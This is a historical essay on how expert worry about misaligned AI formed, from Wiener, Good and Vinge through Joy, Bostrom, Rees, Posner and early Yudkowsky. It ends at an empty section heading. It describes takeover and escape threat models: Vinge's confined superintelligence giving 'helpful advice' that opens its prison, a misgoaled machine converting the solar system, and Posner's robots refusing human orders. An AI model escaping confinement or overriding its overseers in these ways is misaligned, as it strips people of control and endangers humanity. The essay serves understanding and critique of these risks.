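# How expert concern about misaligned AI took shape after 2000

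## What was already believed in 2000

Concern about misaligned AI is the worry that people will build AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers or users intend, and that a capable enough system of this kind could do enormous and irreversible harm. Institutes now work on the problem and governments hold summits about it, but in 2000 very few people were concerned with it. Over the following decade a small group, most prominently the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, developed this concern into a connected argument. They drew much of their material from older work, some by mathematicians who had issued warnings since 1959 and some by forecasters who assumed superhuman machines would arrive and saw little to fear in that.

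### Basic terms

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an everyday example of misalignment. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. The owner may go bankrupt with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier, even though no part of the factory has failed. He wanted money but asked for bottles, because making more bottles ordinarily earns more money.

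We can state the mistake precisely using a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much an agent prefers it. To maximise expected utility, an agent does the same calculation for each available action. It multiplies the score of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

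Suppose the factory can make 10,000 bottles, all of which will sell, or 20,000, of which only half will sell. If the program's utility function is the number of bottles made, it will make 20,000. But if the owner gains £1 on each bottle sold and loses £1 on each one left over, he earns nothing from 20,000 bottles, when he could have earned £10,000 by stopping at 10,000. A more intelligent program with the same utility function would serve him no better, because it would only find more ways to make bottles.

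Around the turn of the century, AI researchers increasingly modelled their systems as agents of this sort (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Most of the decade's arguments about dangerous AI assume the same model. Burden points out that human beings do not obviously choose by maximising anything, so general intelligence can exist without maximising.

The factory program is also narrow, because it can do nothing but run a factory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, as Bostrom uses the word, is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, however it is built.

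### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1960 article he argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to features of a position and occasionally reviewed its past games to find the weights that best fitted the wins. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought the designers of such programs would lack a working understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions.

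Wiener doubted that people could always step in when a machine went wrong. An operator may have a working off switch but not learn in time what the machine is doing. A patient with locomotor ataxia has a similar problem, and may fall over despite having sound muscles because the muscles send back no signals about where the limbs are. Wiener concluded that where a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere, its makers must be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His grimmer example was a machine that learns from war games how to conduct a push-button war. If the scoring of the game does not match what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

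Wiener's argument needs only a fast machine and a badly stated purpose, not a machine smarter than its owner. He expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He offered no method for stating the purpose well. He also saw a conflict in wanting a servant to be both intelligent and obedient, and thought that nobody could have both in full. In *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, Jonah Sinick (2013) was struck by how close Wiener's ideas were to later thinking. He presented the overlap as a discovery, which suggests that Wiener was not yet standard reading in 2013.

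The British statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, assumed that machines would surpass their makers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted a single such machine under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives.

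The most often quoted version of the intelligence explosion argument is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

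Good's condition leaves the problem of control for the machine to solve, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. Good said little about how to make it cooperative, except that he expected people to teach it somewhat as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement.

Still, Good was not a pessimist. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, but conceded that this value could be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the famous passage nearly always omit both the opening claim and the condition that the machine be docile. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the organisation that did most to draw attention to the problem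 of control, ends the quotation just before that condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the intelligence explosion the name most people knew it by in 2000, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it that because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

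Vinge thought Good had recognised the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason, because they would only ensure that someone else built such machines first.

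Vinge thought physical extinction was one possible result. He based this mostly on an analogy with how people treat animals, and didn't explain what goals the machines would have or where those goals would come from. Wiener had worried about goals and Good mainly about power, and in 1993 these concerns were still largely separate. Vinge also acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress would level off in the early 2000s. If the singularity did happen, he thought people could still influence its initial conditions, though he was unsure which conditions to aim for.

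### The optimists

Vinge read his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who expected much the same events and welcomed them, was also a keynote speaker, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that robots would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, learn by 2020, rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030, and reason by 2040. After 2050, later robots could replace people in every essential task. These machines, which he considered "a worthy successor" to humanity, would spread into space, and the Earth would become a kind of nature reserve for the humans who stayed behind.

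Moravec was calm about machines replacing humanity because he thought they could carry on human culture, which people already pass on along with their genes. In *Robot* (1998), he wrote that intelligent machines will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", and so count as "children of our minds". But a machine can learn a skill from people without adopting their goals, and in 1991 Moravec had himself predicted that robots would slowly develop purposes of their own. Anyone who doubted that machines would inherit human values had no reason to share his calm. People also disagreed about whether replacing humanity would be a loss at all if the heirs were worthy, and evidence about machines cannot settle that.

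The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a far larger public. In *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), a New Year's Day interview in MIT Technology Review, he joked about the media frenzy around his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Moravec expected machines to be humanity's heirs, whereas Kurzweil expected them to extend human abilities. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil wrote that the next stage of evolution would be to amplify human intellectual powers with human technology. Kurzweil (2000) described a future in which people without implants could not converse meaningfully with people who had them. On this view, the question of what goals the machines would have hardly comes up, because the machines are part of us. This view does not cover the case in which somebody builds a superhuman machine before the merger, or the merger never happens.

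### AI research and the mailing lists

AI research gave little support to either mood. Moravec, who worked in the field, described programs that played chess at grandmaster level when a person typed in the moves, while the robots that could move the pieces were complicated and unreliable. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He listed the fads of the 1980s, including expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), fuzzy logic and neural networks. Each had produced a few showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

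In the 1990s, most AI researchers worked on particular tasks such as vision, speech or planning. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Attempts at general intelligence were rare, and the term AGI became common only during the 2000s. Cyc, a project in Texas to write common sense down by hand, was a partial exception. Its builders thought the work would take more than a hundred million logical statements.

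Failed predictions also hurt the subject's credibility. Good's date of 1978 had long passed. He later judged that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century, but by 2000 none had been. Vinge had repeated a friend's reminder that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Researchers who cared about their professional reputations had good reason to avoid the subject.

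People discussed it instead on the mailing lists of the transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. The main one in the 1990s was the Extropians list, where an especially optimistic wing of the movement met. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves credits Vinge with much of the growth in discussion there, and says that Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build general intelligence, both came out of that discussion. A second list, SL4, followed. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find ideas about the future.

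A June 2002 post to SL4 gives a fair idea of how the list worked. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil as someone who helped the public understand the singularity and hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, answered that Kurzweil only predicted it. Kurzweil had forecast superhuman AI for 2029 but no break in human understanding until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked him why machines that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil, by Yudkowsky's account, answered that this was one more reason to expect progress in computer chips to stay on its present course. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's singularity was ordinary technological progress under another name. It also left people nothing to do, because it treated that progress as inevitable and certain to be benign.

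This is an opponent's heated account of Kurzweil's views, but it shows where the list's regulars disagreed with the popular optimists. The regulars thought the outcome could go either way and that individuals could affect which. Yudkowsky was by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. In the same post he faulted Kurzweil for doing nothing to accelerate the singularity, so even some of those who worried about the outcome still wanted it to come sooner.

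### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

None of these people spoke of "alignment" as a field. The main term that decade was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are, and stay, beneficial to humanity. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Singularity Institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The other common term was "AI risk". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

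Project names give a rough date for the adoption of the word "alignment". A research forum that opened in 2014 was called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an annual review of the "AI alignment" literature began in 2016, an AI Alignment Prize followed in late 2017, and the AI Alignment Newsletter, a podcast and the Alignment Forum started in 2018. The word was therefore in general use by about 2018, though it is less clear who introduced it.

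The two terms differ in meaning as well as age. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant, but nobody in 2001 would have called it Friendly. Later histories often use "alignment" for the whole period, though the word seldom appears in the original texts.

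## Extinction risk as a category, and the public figures who took it up

Before 2000, the people who worried about superhuman machines wrote mostly for one another. Bill Joy brought the subject to a general readership in April of that year, with a long essay in the technology magazine Wired. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create an influential version of the Unix operating system, so few readers could dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Two years later, Bostrom called the kind of disaster Joy feared an "existential risk" and listed badly programmed AI as one of many examples.

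### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book to read, and one passage described people handing over more and more decisions because machines decided better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

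Joy's own argument begins with his belief that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. One escaped replicator can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Runaway copying could do far more damage in the physical world than on a computer network, where at worst it disables the network. The extreme case was "gray goo", tiny machines that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust.

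Joy also expected that a small group or even one person could use the new technologies to cause a catastrophe. A state needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, but he thought the new technologies would require neither of these, nor a large plant. Knowledge alone would be enough, and he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, so governments could hardly confine the work to secret laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

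Joy then considered several ways to live with such technologies and rejected all but one. Colonists who fled into space would leave most of humanity behind and might take the danger with them. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy pointed out that an immune system can attack the body it protects. He thought any shield would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies, which for Joy included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

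Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to invent but easy to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy wanted a similar inspection system on an unprecedented scale, covering companies and the internet as well as laboratories. It would require new protection for trade secrets, an oath for scientists, and whistleblowers willing to ruin their careers. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and went on running a large secret weapons programme. Biological weapons also had little commercial value, while Joy was asking companies to give up technologies he expected to be enormously profitable.

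Joy argued less carefully about robots than about replicators. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make an intelligent robot possible. A robot species would then be only "a small step" away. He borrowed an analogy from Moravec to describe what would follow. When the Panama isthmus joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Superior robots in a completely free market would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec hoped that the robots would be humanity's children, but Joy flatly denied that they would be.

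Unintended goals play almost no part in Joy's essay, the most widely read warning about AI of its time. Joy never asked what the robots would be trying to achieve, or how their makers would choose it. He came closest when he mentioned Moravec's proposal for laws requiring robots to be "nice", and put Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in a footnote. His machines are dangerous because they multiply and compete, or because people come to depend on them. None of them does harm by doing exactly what its owner asked, as Wiener's bottle factory does.

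### The replies to Joy

In July, Wired printed about ten pages of letters responding to Joy. A member of the Extropians list counted 85 letters in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). He had expected readers to attack Joy as the list had, and was disappointed that most of the letters were favourable. Wired chose which letters to print, so they are poor evidence of what the public thought, but they show which objections came to mind first.

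Many correspondents doubted that anyone could enforce relinquishment. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), John Gilmore, a cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that a ban on nanotechnology would drive it underground and leave everyone else unprepared. He thought a worldwide police force to find the secret laboratories would work about as well as the drug war. Vinge was wary of any ban whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology themselves. Max More, a leading Extropian, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* and added that coercion would turn it into a dystopia.

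The physicist Freeman Dyson was more hopeful about restraint. He thought the real danger came from biotechnology, and noted that biologists had imposed a moratorium on their own DNA research in 1975 and 1976. That pause was temporary and covered a small profession, so it is a precedent for a narrower policy than Joy's.

AI researchers mostly found the robots implausible. Richard Wallace, who ran a chat program called Alice, thought it disingenuous to call robotics the next great threat when most people in the field were "barely scratching out a living". Jim Davies, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, objected that much advanced AI research didn't strain existing computers. He wrote that the bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works. That was a fair description of the field in 2000, but hardware mattered more than Davies allowed, since much of the later progress came from training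 neural networks with far more computing power.

Kurzweil published a longer reply, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), that October. He accepted that the dangers were real and said he had often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, which countless groups pursued for different reasons, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. A broad ban, he said, would deny treatment to the sick and give the least responsible people a monopoly on the expertise.

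Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. They could also adopt the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a device does not contain the instructions for copying itself and must fetch them from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them. Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating their damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from the machines and networks they infect.

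This answers the fear of runaway replicators better than the fear of intelligent machines, because a computer virus doesn't outthink the people who write antivirus software. When Kurzweil summarised Joy's fears, he asked whether people could count on superintelligent robots to remain "reliably friendly", but he spent the rest of the article on nanotechnology and biology and never returned to the question.

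John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled 1950s forecasts that every home would have its own nuclear generator. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since slowed nuclear power almost to a halt. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Futurists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They also argued that the predictions of people such as Thomas Malthus had been wrong partly because people heard the warnings and acted.

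Brown and Duguid considered robots the most remote of Joy's worries. They argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They thought artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could do such things as enter a debate, sing in a choir or survive a committee meeting. Language models can now enter a debate, and they learned to do so largely from text, without the social life that Brown and Duguid thought essential.

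Their point about society has lasted better. In a longer version of the reply, published in *The Invisible Future*, they added that having individual scientists refuse to take part, as Joy urged, would be a weak answer to so large a threat, and that his gloom might discourage the collective action he needed. Still, nearly all their examples are of people reacting to harm or to a product they could already see. Bostrom took up the question of whether reacting in this way would work for a disaster that happens only once.

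### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thanked Joy for discussions, but wrote for a different purpose. He wanted to set one class of danger apart from all others, and so he sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one). An "endurable" harm is one that its victims can recover from or learn to live with. A "terminal" harm kills them, or cripples them for good in a way that radically reduces the life they could have had. His grid has these examples:

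| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it might destroy the cities it hit.

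Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he means the best estimate available at the time. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people responsible for it had to decide based on what they knew then. On this definition, superintelligence can be called a risk without proof that it is possible, as long as there is a reasonable chance that it is.

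### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch", humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, that is, to develop capacities far beyond those of present people. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but it achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything that people value.

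The second class depends on a transhumanist judgement about what is good. If people lived contentedly for another million years but never got past their present technology, Bostrom would count this "technological arrest" as an existential disaster. Someone who sees no loss in staying human can accept his worry about extinction but reject this part of the definition.

Bostrom ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but offered the order only as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that someone shuts down. An engineered virus came fifth.

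Bostrom's entry on AI is only a few sentences long. It says people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to wipe out humanity. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom described the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a "supergoal". The person wanted other things besides the answer, including to be alive to read it, but the machine has the answer as its highest goal and so has no reason to leave the planets intact.

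This is the same error as in Wiener's bottle factory, but with a far more powerful machine. It combines the worries about goals and about power that Wiener and Good had mostly pursued separately. The machine neither hates anyone nor rebels. Bostrom simply assumed that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to act on such a plan, and he didn't explain why competent programmers would make the mistake.

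The same failure appears among Bostrom's "shrieks", where a "flawed superintelligence" takes over and carries out its faulty goals without necessarily ending intelligent life. Bostrom also included a case in which the machine works as designed. A small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and so imposes its peculiar values on the whole future. Today that machine would be called aligned with its owners, but the result is still an existential disaster.

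### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them and then changing what they did. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because the first mistake would leave no one to learn from it, or no one able to undo it. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He expected them to find this hard, because their fears and institutions come from disasters that their ancestors survived and may respond too weakly to something without precedent.

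Safety from extinction is also a global public good. A country that pays for it receives only a small share of the benefit, and every other country benefits without paying, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the rest. Future generations, who have the most to lose, cannot pay or vote.

If Bostrom was right, Brown and Duguid's examples offer limited comfort. Chernobyl's neighbours could slow nuclear power because almost everyone survived the accident and could object. But Bostrom's argument only rules out learning from the final disaster. People could still learn from earlier, smaller failures with the same causes. Whether they would have that chance with AI depended on how suddenly it became powerful, which people disputed for the rest of the decade.

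Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and set no date. He had considered specific dangers one by one, along with indirect evidence such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves, but he didn't calculate the figure from this evidence. He thought even a one per cent probability would justify very serious study, so his case for paying attention doesn't depend on the 25 per cent figure. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk.

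### Changing the order of inventions

Like Joy's critics, Bostrom doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Imperfect rules are good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could cause human extinction.

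He advised governments to influence the timing of inventions instead, an approach he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many states can build weapons. In biology, governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the agents they protect against. This is less demanding than relinquishment, because a delay can help even if the dangerous technology eventually arrives.

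Bostrom applied the principle to AI and concluded that superintelligence should come early. People would have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", but a superintelligence could help with other threats, for instance by designing defences against nanobots. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The argument for hurrying holds only if superintelligence would be about equally dangerous whenever it came. If people need decades to learn how to give a machine the right goals, each year of delay reduces the danger, and the argument weakens or reverses. Bostrom did not weigh this reduction in danger against the benefits, and whether to build or wait remained an open question for years afterwards.

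Bostrom also argued that a powerful country or a coalition should be ready to use force as a last resort. He considered a case in which one laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything from atoms, others will soon have one, and plans for a destructive replicator are already on the internet. If a state then refused all regulation, he thought others could rightly attack it before it had harmed anyone. This policy depends on good judgement, because the attackers would be acting on a forecast that nobody could check in advance. Gilmore had objected to relinquishment by raising the prospect of a global police force. Bostrom's alternative sounds milder, but in the worst case it also ends in coercion.

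Bostrom offered individuals a rule of thumb called "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Because no one can remove every existential risk, the worst possible result of any action includes extinction. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near or, as Bostrom put it, start partying.

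### Rees and Posner

Joy was an engineer, and Bostrom was a young philosopher writing in a transhumanist journal. Two better established figures soon published books on catastrophe. One was Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that he had called his book *Our Final Century?*, but his publisher removed the question mark and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

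Rees (2003) gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100 without a severe setback. Bostrom (2009) reported this as the odds that "we shall survive the twenty-first century", which sounds more like a forecast about extinction. The two claims differ because civilisation could collapse and leave many survivors. Bostrom had drawn this distinction himself in 2002.

AI contributed little to Rees's pessimism. He knew of the idea that machines might design still better machines, but he was sceptical of the singularity and feared biological accidents and attacks much more. His book made it respectable for a leading scientist to discuss the end of civilisation, but it did little to strengthen the case for worrying about machine goals. He gave AI far more prominence about twelve years later, in *How soon will robots take over the world*.

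Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, took robots more seriously. According to Rosen's *Risky Business* (2004), Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* inspired Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Posner expected robots of human and then superhuman intelligence within decades, and thought they might have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees. In a passage that MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* reproduces, he wrote, "Unless carefully programmed, the robots might prove indiscriminately destructive". The philosopher John Searle had told Kurzweil, in the hotel bar where Joy's worries began, that robots could never be conscious, but Posner added that they could be destructive even if they were not.

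MIRI found no sign that Posner knew the work of Good, Moravec, Joy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and concluded that he had reached similar worries on his own. He was only partly independent, though, because he had read Kurzweil and agreed with him that a computer which reached human intelligence would "roar past it". He shared this forecast with the others but drew the alarming conclusion from it himself. The danger he imagined also differed from Bostrom's, in which a calculating machine never reconsiders its goals. Posner's robots become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species.

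Posner used cost-benefit analysis, in which a government multiplies the cost of a disaster by its probability in a given year and compares the result with the yearly cost of prevention. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he stressed that both figures must be annual, since comparing one year's spending with the total loss would justify almost anything. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that the libertarian Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* ridiculed. At odds of one in ten million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, and a government should spend up to that amount to remove the risk entirely. At one in a thousand, the amount rises to $600 billion.

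The method shows that even a remote risk can justify real spending, but it requires a probability, and no one had an estimate for superintelligence that others would accept. The $600 trillion price put on extinction is also contestable. Divided among the people alive in 2004, it comes to less than $100,000 each, far below the millions of dollars that American regulators allowed for a single life. That leaves nothing for future generations, who account for most of the loss in Bostrom's calculation.

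Posner also disagreed with the transhumanists about what would be worth saving. Bostrom had classed the permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster, and the economist David Friedman had described the conversion of people into nearly immortal "near-gods" as the great benefit of fast scientific progress. Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, doubted that it was a benefit at all. He observed that people usually regard early hominids as an extinct species, even though modern humans descend from them, and he suspected that the change to near-gods might be extinction in the same sense.

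However, AI was a minor subject in Posner's book. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and runaway reactions among his cases, but not AI. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, was disappointed that Posner had paid so little attention to AI. Posner's concrete proposals, such as a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments, were meant for dangers that officials could already describe.

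### Governments and the 2008 volume

Governments said little about any of this before 2010. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a large report on converging technologies, which focused on how nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science could together improve human performance. The report was closer to Kurzweil's hopes than to Joy's fears. Congress went a little further in its nanotechnology act of 2003, which listed artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns for the national research programme to consider. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, was one of the few members of Congress to speak about machines more intelligent than people. The Joint Economic Committee's 2007 report on nanotechnology discussed the singularity, chiefly as a consequence of accelerating progress.

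Elsewhere, officials thought about robots in social and legal terms. A 2006 horizon scan for the British government considered whether robots might one day claim rights. In 2007 South Korea announced a robot ethics charter to prevent people from abusing robots and robots from harming people, and journalists compared it to Asimov's laws. None of these documents was about a machine that pursues a badly specified goal. The American act of 2003 came closest by treating superhuman AI as a concern, but it did not explain what the concern was.

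Academic publishers were more receptive. Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection the two editors had conceived in Oxford in 2004. Its subject was broader than existential risk because it included disasters that kill millions but leave humanity able to recover. Specialists wrote about volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Rees wrote the foreword, and Posner wrote a chapter on public policy.

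*Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) used the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 to show how small yearly risks add up. Engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33 per cent a year, which means a nearly one in ten chance of at least one flood in thirty years. Officials knew the yearly figure and still did too little. For AI, there was no record of past events from which to estimate a yearly risk. The same volume's chapter on AI, by Yudkowsky, was largely about the goals an AI would have.

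## Friendly AI and the choice of values

In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted someone to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and he expected it to work out for itself what was right. By 2003 he thought that anyone who built one without a much deeper understanding of goals would destroy the world by accident. Most of the evidence for this change comes from essays he wrote in 2008. In one, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he was not sure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year". The messages of his that survive from the time support the outline of his account.

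### Superintelligence as soon as possible

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he had an argument that should persuade anyone to build a superintelligence, whatever they believed about morality. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility adds nothing to an expected utility calculation. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need something more intelligent to find it. Building the machine therefore has the higher expected utility as long as there is any chance that life has a meaning. According to the argument, anyone who objected that the machine might exterminate humanity had to mean either that extermination was right or that nothing was right.

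The argument depends on an assumption that Yudkowsky didn't notice at the time. He thought any mind that understood what it should do would be motivated to do it, so a machine that discovered the right thing to do would automatically do it. Without that assumption, a machine could understand morality perfectly and still ignore it.

In an email exchange in December 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that very intelligent people can be wicked, and that recognising what is good is different from being motivated to do it. He wanted designers to build strong moral drives into AI, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He feared that any values people built in would contain errors, which might grow as the machine developed. For instance, a rigid definition of "human" could force people to live for ever in a form they were forbidden to change.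 He wanted to program the machine to look for correct answers, and he thought it would be immoral even to make sure that it was kind to humans.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that until 2000 he had favoured a sort of Manhattan Project that would try every promising approach to AI at once. By 2001 he had added Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case his views about morality were wrong. He gave up an earlier idea for an open-source project but still expected the Singularity Institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

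### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

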